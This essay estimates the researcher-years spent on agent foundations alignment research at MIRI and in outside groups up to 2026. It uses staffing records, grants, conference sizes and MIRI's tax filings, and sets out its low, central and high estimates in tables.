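In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. Hiring began slowly. MIRI (2018) reported two additions by late November 2018, and the review of that year listed three: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. These three hires brought the team from 11 at the end of 2017 to 14 a year later, and it reached 19 by the end of 2019. These figures may be off by one, because Bensinger announced in the summer of 2018 that Buck Shlegeris had joined, but the review does not list Shlegeris among the three hires.

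Agent foundations got very little of this growth. MIRI was still recruiting for it, but "at a much slower pace" than for its new projects, and it described none of the hires it named in 2018 and 2019 as agent foundations researchers. Kmett was an expert on the programming language Haskell, and Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer. Evan Hubinger worked on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers trained it for, and planned to solve it for a particular way of building AI from existing machine learning.

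Four staff members appear repeatedly in MIRI's reports on agent foundations. Garrabrant led the research. Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* with him, as well as a long series of posts on decision theory. Eisenstat found several results on logical uncertainty and on how an agent can trust its successors. Benson-Tilsen worked with Eisenstat on a Bayesian version of logical induction. If all four worked on agent foundations full-time, they contributed 4 researcher-years in each of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the interns bring the 2018 total to 4.5.

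The estimate for 2017 is also 4 researcher-years. Garrabrant was at MIRI all year, and Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who arrived during the year, may have contributed 2 researcher-years between them. The remaining researcher-year covers part of Taylor's, Herreshoff's and Soares's time. Taylor was still working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant in the spring on how a prediction method could produce subagents with the wrong goals, and Soares wrote about decision theory.

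Four could be too high. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlights public work on agent foundations by only two staff members, Garrabrant and Demski. Garrabrant had devised Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between agent and environment for granted. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen may have been working on something else, so the low figures for these years are between 2.5 and 3.

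Four could also be too low, because some agent foundations research was private. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Garrabrant had underestimated how much of that year's research would stay private. People outside the four may have worked on agent foundations without publishing, so the high figures, about 6 a year, add two people.

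MIRI's publications are therefore a misleading guide to how it divided its time. The *2018 AI safety literature review and charity comparison* reasonably concluded from them that MIRI's turn towards machine learning had been smaller than expected, because most of the published work still looked like agent foundations. But MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and the staffing figures support this. Four people would have been about a fifth of its research time that year.

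MIRI may never have had an official division of researchers' time to report. It described its management in 2019 as pretty flat, with its more mathematical research following the views and taste of individual researchers.

### What was the undisclosed research?

MIRI described its second research programme in general terms. Soares says it grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, and that Fallenstein began a predecessor around 2015. The researchers wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and easy to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. They also looked for parts of thinking that a machine could carry out in a way people could follow, and ran experiments on some alignment problems. In all of this work they built software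 to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell.

Soares gave several reasons for keeping the details private. A theory that made AI easier to align might also make it easier to build. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that half-finished ideas would be much use to them.

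In 2019, Soares reported slower progress on the programme than expected. By December 2020 he considered that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This doesn't affect the count of researcher-years, which measures time worked regardless of results.

One can estimate the time involved by taking MIRI's whole research team and removing everything else. In 2019 the team averaged 16.5 people. Take off 1 for the half of their time that Soares and Yudkowsky spent on other things, and 4 for agent foundations:

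$$16.5 - 1 - 4 = 11.5 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The same calculation gives 3 researcher-years for 2017, after deducting another 1.5 for the last months of the machine-learning agenda. It gives 8 for 2018, including half a year for interns, and 14 for 2020, after deducting one year for Hubinger, whose public research was on other subjects. The total for the four years is 36.5 researcher-years, more than twice what went to agent foundations.

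This is an upper estimate for the second programme because it includes everything left over. MIRI called the programme its largest focus but ran many other projects in parallel, most of them also private. Shlegeris spent some of his time recruiting. Kmett worked on making programming languages both efficient and reliable. Soares thought this work was valuable, but it was already Kmett's own ambition before MIRI hired him.

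There is a case for counting all of the 36.5 researcher-years as agent foundations. Soares called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and thought that people not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either. While concentrating on the new work, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which was on the 2014 agenda.

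The case against counting the new people is that most of them were there to write software. MIRI partly attributed the slow progress of 2018 to the usual difficulties of software development, which suggests that much of the time went into code. Looking back in 2020, Soares described the work as an attempt to find practical foundations for a kind of AI that people could align. That is closer to designing a new type of machine than to working out what an agent is. MIRI also treated the two programmes as distinct. It hired for them separately and told mathematicians that its summer programme suited agent foundations better than the new work.

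A third seems a reasonable fraction for the wide count. Only one of the three themes that Soares listed, new foundations for optimisation, is clearly basic theory, and he did not explain how the researchers divided their time among them. This argument is crude, and somebody with inside knowledge could quickly replace it with a better one.

### 2021–2023: contraction

At the end of 2020, some staff on the 2017 programme were leaving MIRI, while others were trying to rescue the programme or exploring something else. MIRI later said it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. By its own account, it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking to other people in the field, and giving "smaller-scale support" to agent foundations and the 2017 programme. In 2023 it began to move into policy and public communication.

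The estimates for 2021 to 2023 are the least certain since 2014 because no headcount is available. Work on agent foundations clearly continued, since Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, a new approach to inferring cause and effect, in 2021, and the team still existed in 2024. It is less clear who else was on the team and how much of their time they spent on this work. The central estimate is 3.5 researcher-years in 2021 and 3 in each of 2022 and 2023, assuming that the group of four from 2020 shrank slightly or had slightly less time available.

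McAleese's figure of ten FTEs for MIRI covers anyone there who did technical research of any kind, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the total of 9.5 researcher-years for these three years. If all ten had worked on agent foundations, the total would be 30. The high figure of 6 a year is based on the assumptions that he was right about the size of the team and that more than half of it worked on agent foundations.

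His figure of ten people is also the only available basis for estimating MIRI's other research in this period. About three of the ten worked on agent foundations, which leaves seven. If those seven spent half their time on research and half on strategy and public debate, they contributed 3.5 researcher-years annually. That is probably too low for 2021, when some of the large 2020 team may still have been at MIRI.

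### 2024 to the present

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and sponsored the team, but had grown steadily more pessimistic about whether such work could produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding, managed by MIRI. They decided against both, and Garrabrant and his colleagues left to continue as independent researchers.

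Half a year's work by three people would be 1.5 researcher-years, but that is too high. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the discussions leading to this decision, and later the search for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. If the others lost about a third of their time in the same way, the team contributed about 1 researcher-year in 2024.

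In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that it was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had a new technical governance team (MIRI, 2024). A little of the alignment research could have been agent foundations, so the high column includes 1 researcher-year for 2025 and 2026 together. The central estimate is zero. A research post at MIRI now involves governance work. The projects suggested in its job notice *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* include the US president's legal powers to intervene in AI development, and how international agreements could cover companies and research institutions.

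### The yearly estimates

The table combines these figures. The low, central and high columns show researcher-years on agent foundations, and the next column shows the central estimate for MIRI's other research, most of which is undisclosed.

| Year | Low | Central | High | Other research | Main evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2000–2012 | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | Mostly outreach; some early decision theory |
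| 2013 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | – | Extrapolation from later years |
| 2014 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | – | Three or four researchers by December |
| 2015 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | – | Core team doubled to about seven |
| 2016 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | – | Eight names; half changed agenda in August |
| 2017 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | Six named hires; machine-learning group left |
| 2018 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8 | Three hires; four names on agent foundations |
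| 2019 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11.5 | Eight research staff added in two years |
| 2020 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 | 14 | Team of 20 from February |
| 2021 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 | Cutbacks; no headcount |
| 2022 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | "Smaller-scale support"; no headcount |
| 2023 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | Start of the move to policy |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Team left at the end of June |
| 2025–2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Research mainly on governance |
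| **Total** | **28.5** | **43** | **72** | **48** | |

The central estimates by period are 3 researcher-years before 2013, 13 for 2013–2016, 16.5 for 2017–2020, 9.5 for 2021–2023, and 1 since then. They barely reflect MIRI's large expansion after 2017, because its agent foundations team stayed at about four people while its annual spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

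If none of the other research counts, MIRI's contribution is 43 researcher-years. If all of it counts, the figure is 91. With a third of it, as in the wide count, the figure is

$$43 + \frac{48}{3} = 59 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

A tenth would give 48 researcher-years and two-thirds would give 75. The choice of fraction therefore matters about as much as the total uncertainty about who was on the agent foundations team each year. But even the high estimate plus all the undisclosed work comes to 120 researcher-years, half of what the simple multiplication gave.

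## How much work was done outside MIRI?

By the middle count, people outside MIRI have probably put about 93 researcher-years into agent foundations, roughly twice MIRI's 43. About 23 of these belong in the narrow count. Most of the rest went into successor programmes such as the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions.

The evidence is worse than it is for MIRI because many researchers outside it lived on short grants, moved between projects and never reported their hours. Most of the figures below are therefore a plausible number of people multiplied by the years they were active, and some are little better than guesses. All of them cover work through the end of 2026.

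### Three small organisations

CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, has the longest record. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher. The appeal describes a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. It raised nothing on Manifund. Arb Research also names Gergely Szücs for 2025, which may be why it estimates three FTEs rather than two.

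Kosoy's work from 2017 to 2022 comes to 6 researcher-years if it was full-time, and Appel's contract work might add 1.5. The Shallow Reviews give 8 more for 2023 to 2025, and another 2.5 for 2026 brings the total to 18. MIRI paid for some of this time through grants to Kosoy, but the estimate for MIRI left out its research associates, so none of the time is counted twice.

Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, has something rare in this field, which is a record of hours. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes four fellows on a programme that at first lasted three months. Going by headcount, they contributed

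$$4 \times \frac{3}{12} = 1 \text{ researcher-year.}$$

But Altair paid them by the hour, at $25, and by mid-February had paid out about $24,000. A working year of 250 eight-hour days has 2,000 hours, so the fellows actually contributed

$$\frac{24{,}000}{25} = 960 \text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{960}{2{,}000} \approx 0.5 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The headcount method is off by a factor of two because the fellows chose their own hours and worked less than Altair had planned.

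Altair had a $60,000 grant and extended the programme with what was left. About $3,800 was spent on a website, illustrations, editing and talks. If the fellows received all the rest, they worked about 2,250 hours, or 1.1 researcher-years. They also spent most of the first three months learning the background, so if their time is counted at half weight, like that of MIRI's interns, the total is below 0.6 researcher-years.

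These hours suggest that McAleese's 5 FTEs for Dovetail in 2025 are too high. Altair says the fellowship had five people, including himself, so McAleese probably counted people rather than FTEs. A better figure for 2025 is about 2.5, counting Altair, the fellows' hours and some allowance for later recruits. Altair also reports three years of research by early 2025, which fits a start in 2022. Adding 2.5 researcher-years for each of 2025 and 2026 to the earlier 4 for 2022 to 2024 gives Dovetail a total of 9.

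Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's group, was largest at the start. The 2023 Shallow Review guessed that it had three FTEs and reported at least $438,000 in funding, which could pay several people for a year. The next edition found only $55,000 in publicly announced funding, and McAleese gave the group 1 FTE in 2025. These figures suggest 3 researcher-years in 2023 and 1 in each of the next two years.

### Researchers living on grants

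John Wentworth was already publishing on abstraction in 2020. David Lorell seems to have joined him by 2023, when the Shallow Review guessed that two FTEs were working on natural abstractions. If Wentworth has worked full-time since 2020 and Lorell since 2023, they have contributed 7 and 4 researcher-years respectively. Some of this time went into a proposal for an AI that accepts shutdown, which also belongs in the middle count.

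The time worked by former MIRI staff is harder to estimate. Three people working full time from July 2024 to the end of 2026 would give 7.5 researcher-years, but Abram Demski left MIRI without secure funding, and nobody has said how long he and the others spent looking for it. They did keep working, and Arb Research's list of research from 2025 includes Demski's work on trust between an agent and its successors, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which he calls condensation, and a paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between levels of abstraction. If they averaged two-thirds of full time, the total is 5 researcher-years. About 3 of these belong in the narrow count, and the other 2 belong under natural abstractions.

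Several people do formal work on corrigibility outside MIRI. Excluding Wentworth and Lorell, the main names in the Shallow Reviews' lists are Elliott Thornley, who studies what preferences would let an agent accept shutdown, and Michael Cohen, who works with Marcus Hutter on cautious agents. An average of 1.5 FTEs from 2023 to 2026 makes 6 researcher-years. Eight years of Stuart Armstrong's time at the Future of Humanity Institute would add 4, assuming he spent half of it on corrigibility and related problems.

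There were also many small projects. The 2023 Shallow Review lists about six FTEs on these: one person formalising the boundary between an agent and its environment, two looking for a formal definition of disempowerment, one studying predictions that influence what they predict, and perhaps two studying idealised goal-directed thinking. The true figure is probably lower, because the two people working on disempowerment had $60,300 between them and the one working on predictions had $33,200. At a modest $60,000 a year, these grants would fund about 1.5 researcher-years, half of what the FTE figures imply. Halving the total of six gives three researcher-years annually, or 15 from 2022 to 2026.

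This is the least certain of the estimates, because these projects come and go and it is debatable whether some of them belong in the field. The upper estimate of 30 allows for larger efforts, such as the work of Jan Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group on agents made of smaller agents, which had four FTEs in 2023.

### Groups that overlap in part

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to prevent future AI systems from causing suffering on a vast scale, above all through conflict with one another. The 2023 Shallow Review listed it as having 15 FTEs. Much of its research is game theory or experiments on present-day models, but some is clearly alignment-oriented decision theory. For example, one 2023 piece is about updatelessness, the policy of acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning certain facts. One person doing such work full-time every year from 2016 would add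 11 researcher-years to the narrow count. All three counts exclude the rest of CLR's work.

Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University had about seven FTEs in 2023. Its members have written about rational choice with limited computation, games between agents that can simulate each other, and how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. These topics fit agent foundations well enough, but the motive is less clear. In a criticism of itself submitted to the Shallow Review, the lab wrote that "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". Counting a quarter of seven FTEs for each year from 2023 to 2026 gives 7 researcher-years. The 2024 edition lists Caspar Oesterheld under both CLR and the lab, so adding up the two groups' full staff counts him twice.

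Hutter's students and collaborators mostly belong with the academics below. The exceptions are work on embedded agents, chiefly Cole Wyeth's, and part of what Wyeth's new organisation did in 2026. Together these seem to amount to about two researcher-years.

The table gives the central estimates, with a range for each source.

| Source | Years active | People at a time | Narrow count | Added in middle count | Range |
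|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CORAL | 2017–2026 | 1–3 | – | 18 | 12–25 |
| Dovetail | 2022–2026 | 1–5 | – | 9 | 6–14 |
| Orthogonal | 2023–2025 | 1–3 | – | 5 | 2–8 |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2020–2026 | 1–2 | – | 11 | 7–14 |
| Former MIRI staff | 2024–2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3–7 |
| Formal work on corrigibility | 2013–2026 | 1–3 | – | 10 | 5–20 |
| Other grant-funded projects | 2022–2026 | 3–6 | – | 15 | 6–30 |
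| CLR (part) | 2016–2026 | 1–2 | 11 | – | 5–25 |
| Conitzer's laboratory (part) | 2023–2026 | 1–3 | 7 | – | 2–14 |
| Work on embedded AIXI | 2024–2026 | 1–7 | 2 | – | 1–4 |
| **Total** | | | **23** | **70** | **49–161** |

CLR and Conitzer's laboratory account for 18 of the 23 researcher-years in the narrow figure. Someone who thinks neither group does agent foundations would count only 5.

### Workshops, fellowships and volunteers

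Short events look large in a list of activities and small in researcher-years. Take a workshop with 20 people that lasts ten days. At 250 working days a year, it comes to

$$\frac{20 \times 10}{250} = 0.8 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

MIRI ran workshops and summer programmes for years, but a full attendance record is hard to find. If it held two events of this size a year from 2013 to 2019, the 14 events would come to about 11 researcher-years. Some attendees were MIRI staff, whose time is already in MIRI's total, and many of the others were there to learn. Halving the figure to account for this gives about 6 researcher-years.

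MIRI supported local groups, called MIRIx groups, that met to study and work on its problems. Five groups of five people, meeting for one full day a month over five years, would put in 1,500 days, or 6 researcher-years. Counting that time at half weight gives 3 researcher-years.

MATS and PIBBSS are programmes that pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for a few months. Most of their fellows don't work on agent foundations. If ten fellows a year worked on it for three months each from 2022 to 2026, they contributed 12.5 researcher-years, or about 6 at half weight. Ten a year may be too many. The Dovetail fellows are already counted under Dovetail.

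For conferences, there are at least published sizes. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day meeting in March 2026 for about 35 people, the third in its series. Sessions covered decision theory, logical induction and abstraction, among other topics, so all of it counts:

$$\frac{35 \times 5}{250} = 0.7 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The larger ILIAD conference also lasts five days. ILIAD's *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* gives an expected attendance of 150 to 200 for August 2026, which comes to about 3.5 researcher-years. But agent foundations is only one of the six topics listed, and a sixth of the time is about 0.6 researcher-years. Three conferences of each kind, at these sizes, add up to about 4 researcher-years. Most attendees already do such research for a living, so only about 1 of those 4 researcher-years adds to the total.

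Unpaid work on internet forums probably matters more. In 2020 Gavin Leech, who later worked on the Shallow Reviews, counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018. He knew of 37 who worked on AI safety full-time, which leaves 57. If a third of those 57 wrote about agent foundations and spent a day a month on it, they put in about 0.9 researcher-years annually. The forum LessWrong had hosted similar discussions since 2009. At one researcher-year annually, forum work from 2009 to 2026 comes to 18 researcher-years, or 9 if it is given half weight.

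| Source | Full time | Counted in wide count |
|---|---:|---:|
| MIRI workshops and summer programmes | 11 | 6 |
| MIRIx groups | 6 | 3 |
| MATS, PIBBSS and similar fellowships | 12.5 | 6 |
| Conferences | 4 | 1 |
| Unpaid forum work | 18 | 9 |
| **Total** | **51.5** | **25** |

Nearly every input here is an assumption, and a different choice could double or halve the total. Short-term work would rival the 93 researcher-years of longer-term work only under very different assumptions. Hours are a poor measure of both amateur and professional work, since a good idea about decision theory may take only a weekend.

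### Academics and the relevance discount

Academia is so large that a tiny fraction of it can outweigh everyone above. Leech made this argument about AI safety as a whole in 2020. People drawn to the field because it was neglected, he thought, had counted only those who said they were working on it. Some research on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research on present systems will help with advanced ones. He wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as

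$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL).$$

*C* is the share of research that is about capabilities, and *CS* is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety. *S* is the share of research that is directly about short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety research that carries over to the long-term problem.

Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. To illustrate the argument with a figure of 90,000 and invented percentages, suppose that 90% of research is on capabilities and 5% of that also counts as short-term safety, that another 2% of research is on short-term safety alone, and that a tenth of all short-term safety work carries over. Then *SR*, the share of research adjacent to AI safety, is 0.65%, or 585 people. Leech also assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than direct work,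 which leaves the equivalent of 117 people. A review of the field for 2019 found about 110 researchers working on AI safety directly.

The most important reply was that alignment needs focused attention, and that people with other goals will rarely help with its core problems. The commenter guessed that the direct community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and concluded that Leech's discount was much too small. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders work on topics related to almost any cause. Plenty of academics study animals, for example, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected.

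I think the first reply is closer to Leech's claim than it seems. Leech had claimed only that the two contributions were of the same order of magnitude. If the direct community does 70% of the valuable work, academics do 30%, which is more than two-fifths as much. He later wrote of his own post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and asked for any measure of productivity that could replace his headcount, but nobody seems to have supplied one.

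The argument applies less clearly to agent foundations. Leech's best examples are robustness and transparency, which companies want for their own reasons, whereas no company needs a theory of embedded agency to sell a product. But Leech noted that several models in the style of agent foundations came from academia, and one commenter expected progress on hard mathematical and philosophical questions to come by luck, from academics free to follow their interests. Another asked how much of its usefulness work on embedded agency would lose if the researcher had never heard of existential risk from AI. The answer was that the loss might be only 10%, but that 98% would not be very surprising either.

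Given that much disagreement, it is better to show how the total changes with the fraction of academic work counted. The academics fall into a near group and a far group. The near group consists of Hutter's students and collaborators, the rest of Conitzer's laboratory, and the researchers who model agents with causal diagrams, some of whom work at Google DeepMind. Five people working with Hutter for 14 years would make 70 researcher-years, the other three-quarters of Conitzer's laboratory would add 21, and six people working on causal models for six years would add 36. The far group consists of philosophers, economists and computer scientists who study rational choice, limited reasoning and strategic interaction for other reasons. A hundred FTEs for 14 years would make 1,400 researcher-years, though the real number could easily be several times higher.

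The next table counts each academic researcher-year at 50%, 10% or 1%. The last row compares the result with the 93 researcher-years of direct work outside MIRI.

| | Undiscounted | At 50% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near group | 127 | 64 | 13 | 1 |
| Far group | 1,400 | 700 | 140 | 14 |
| **Both** | **1,527** | **764** | **153** | **15** |
| Academic share of all work outside MIRI | 94% | 89% | 62% | 14% |

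If 50% of academic work is counted, the estimate consists mostly of academic decision theory, and the number of people who worked at CORAL or Dovetail hardly affects it. If 1% is counted, academics contribute about as much as CORAL alone. Leech's 80% discount leaves 20%, which would give 305 researcher-years before any filter for relevance.

A single fraction for everyone is hard to defend, however. Somebody who proves theorems about AIXI is much more likely to help than somebody who studies how shoppers choose between brands. It seems reasonable to count causal models at 50%, Hutter's circle and Conitzer's laboratory at 10%, and the far group at 1%:

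$$18 + 7 + 2 + 14 = 41 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The Alignment Research Center's research on estimating what neural networks will do also needs a discount, although the center is not academic. Four FTEs from 2021 through 2026 make 24 researcher-years, and counting a quarter of them gives 6. Including the 25 from short-term and unpaid work, research outside MIRI adds 72 researcher-years to the wide count. A third of those come from the far group and from forum work, for which there is hardly any evidence.

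### Who is active in 2025 and 2026?

On the middle count, the sources in the first table add up to about 18 FTEs in 2025 and 17 in 2026. That is more people than MIRI ever had on agent foundations, but they work in many small groups, and few of them have money for more than a year or two.

The main new group is AIXI Labs, which began in 2026 with a core team of Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. Two research fellows and two PIBBSS fellows have joined them, working on topics from agent foundations to reinforcement learning theory. The team wants to model risks and safety measures with variants of AIXI, then test the results on agents built from language models. Hutter's wider circle is also growing. *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* invites agent foundations researchers to join it, and reports that more students apply to Hutter than he can advise.

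Counting all seven people at AIXI Labs as an addition to agent foundations would be a mistake. The organisation plans to do more experimental work from its next round of fellowships. Wyeth also now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon, and is moving from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" towards direct safety research. MIRI's leaders cited the same worry about time when their team left in 2024.

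Sequent, another new non-profit, is even harder to classify. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that it was founded by researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. They want methods that would justify confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. Agent foundations researchers have long had this goal, but Timaeus's previous work is closer to interpretability, so the estimate excludes Sequent for now.

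Governments now fund some of this work. Arb Research lists UK AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, among the funders of the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025. AIXI Labs has a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs with companies and other governments. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Probably only a small part of that money will go to agent foundations, because the projects cover fields from economics to cognitive science and none of the three that UK AISI describes in detail is on agent foundations.

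UK AISI had said it would open a second round of applications in the summer, but its later notice, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

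## What total do the pieces add up to, and how uncertain is it?

By the end of 2026, people will have spent about 136 researcher-years on agent foundations by the middle count. The narrow count gives about 66 and the wide count about 224.

None of these figures is precise. The middle total could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 205 researcher-years. The wide total depends so heavily on its discounts that it is closer to an illustration than an estimate.

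### Adding up the pieces

For each person *p* and year *y*, let *r* be the fraction of a full-time year that the person spent on research, and let *s* be the fraction of that research that falls within scope. The total is

$$T = \sum_{p}\sum_{y} r_{p,y} \times s_{p,y}.$$

Jessica Taylor, for example, worked full-time at MIRI in 2016 but moved to the machine-learning agenda in August. For that year *r* is 1 and *s* is 7/12, so Taylor adds about 0.58 researcher-years. In the wide count, *s* also includes the discount for relevance.

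Hardly anyone has published their own *r* and *s*, so for most groups the estimate multiplies the number of people by a group average, which is the same sum with less detail.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI, agent foundations | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Outside MIRI, core topics | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Outside MIRI, successor programmes | – | 70 | 70 |
| MIRI, other research (one-third) | – | – | 16 |
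| Academics and the Alignment Research Center (discounted) | – | – | 47 |
| Short-term and unpaid work (discounted) | – | – | 25 |
| **Total** | **66** | **136** | **224** |
| **Range** | **45–110** | **95–205** | **130–450** |

For the middle count, adding up the low figures for MIRI and every outside group gives 78 researcher-years, and adding up the high figures gives 233. The true total would be at one of these extremes only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were all independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of 115 to 175. Some of the errors are probably shared, so the table averages the low ends of these two ranges and the high ends, rounding each to the nearest five. The same method gives 45 to 110 for the narrow count.

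The wide count needs a different method because its main inputs are choices about which work is relevant. The low end starts from 95 researcher-years and adds a tenth of MIRI's other research, 1% of academic work, half the central figure for short-term and unpaid work, and nothing from the Alignment Research Center. The high end starts from 205 researcher-years and adds two-thirds of MIRI's other research, 10% of academic work, twice the central figure for short-term and unpaid work, and half of the Alignment Research Center's time. These inputs all move together because someone who counts more of one kind of neighbouring work will probably count more of the others.

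Even 450 is not a ceiling. Counting half of all the academic work would bring the wide total to about 950 researcher-years.

The totals also hide a change in who does the work:

| Period | MIRI | Outside, narrow | Narrow total | Middle total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2000–2012 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2013–2016 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2017–2020 | 16.5 | 4 | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| 2021–2023 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 14.25 | 35.5 |
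| 2024–2026 | 1 | 13.25 | 14.25 | 53 |
| **Total** | **43** | **23** | **66** | **136** |

Work on the core problems has stayed at about five researcher-years annually since 2017, even though MIRI's team left in 2024. Nearly all of the growth has been in the successor programmes. About two-fifths of the middle total of 136 researcher-years dates from 2024 or later, so anyone who judges the field by results published before then is judging about 83 researcher-years of work.

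### Checking the total against money

MIRI had to report its spending to the US tax authorities every year, whether or not it disclosed who was on its research team. Its spending is therefore a partly independent check on the headcounts.

Economists measure research effort in a similar way. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides US investment in research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, the number of skilled people the money could have hired. By this measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s.

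This method needs changes to work for MIRI. Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending by a wage, so they count money spent on laboratories and equipment as researchers. This has little effect on comparisons between decades if equipment's share of the budget stays about the same, but it inflates the total for a single organisation. They also count someone paid twice that wage as two people. That may be reasonable if higher pay reflects greater ability, but a researcher-year measures only time.

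The check for MIRI is therefore to take its total spending, keep the share that supported research, and divide by the full cost of employing a researcher for a year. MIRI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show expenses of $43.6 million for 2013 to 2023.

MIRI had about 30 staff at the end of 2019, and its research team was about to reach 20, so it seems reasonable to count two-thirds of its staff as researchers for 2017 to 2020. This estimate uses half for the other years, because MIRI was still moving away from community-building in 2013 and was moving into policy and public communication by 2023.

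**Full cost of a researcher.** The assumed salary is $70,000 for 2013 to 2016, which is what Nate Soares earned in 2016. It is $130,000 for 2017 to 2020, close to what Nick Tarleton and James Payor earned in 2019, and $180,000 for 2021 to 2023. The five research fellows in the 2023 filing earned about $180,000 to $240,000, but the filings list only the best-paid staff, so the average was probably towards the bottom of that range.

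Salaries made up 46% of MIRI's spending in the first of these periods, 53% in the second and 61% in the third. Dividing each assumed salary by the matching percentage spreads rent, benefits, events and administration over the whole staff, and gives full costs of about $150,000, $240,000 and $300,000 per person.

| Period | Spending | Research share | Full cost per researcher | Researcher-years from money | Researcher-years from names |
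|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013–2016 | $5.1M | 1/2 | $150,000 | 17 | 14.5 |
| 2017–2020 | $19.5M | 2/3 | $240,000 | 54 | 55.5 |
| 2021–2023 | $19.0M | 1/2 | $300,000 | 32 | 20 |
| **Total** | **$43.6M** | | | **103** | **90** |

The last column covers all of MIRI's research by adding up the estimates for agent foundations, the undisclosed research, the machine-learning agenda and Evan Hubinger's work in 2020.

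The two totals differ by about 14%, which is closer agreement than such an imprecise method can be expected to give. If the full cost per researcher-year were a quarter higher in every period, the money-based total would fall to 82 researcher-years, and if it were a quarter lower, the total would rise to 137. If half of the spending in 2017 to 2020 supported research, instead of two-thirds, the estimate for those years would fall from 54 to 41. Comparing the two totals could therefore reveal a twofold error in MIRI's total research time, but not an error of a fifth.

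The spending figures should also exclude some costs. In 2018, MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and paid all the attendees' expenses. It also housed AI Impacts, an independent research group, and left the group's funding out of its own budget figures. If the tax filings include AI Impacts, the spending figures are slightly too high.

The two estimates differ most for 2021 to 2023, when the one based on money is 12 researcher-years higher than the one based on names. A few very high salaries explain part of the gap. Edward Kmett earned about $600,000 in 2021 and Eliezer Yudkowsky about $573,000 in 2023, so dividing by a typical salary counts each of them as three people. But the estimate based on names is probably also too low. MIRI still employed Abram Demski in 2023 in addition to the five fellows, so it had at least six researchers, not counting any of Soares's or Yudkowsky's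 time.

Only two of those six, Garrabrant and Demski, appear regularly in MIRI's reports on agent foundations, so the missing time more likely belongs to MIRI's other research. If all 12 researcher-years belong there, the wide total rises by 4 and the other totals do not change.

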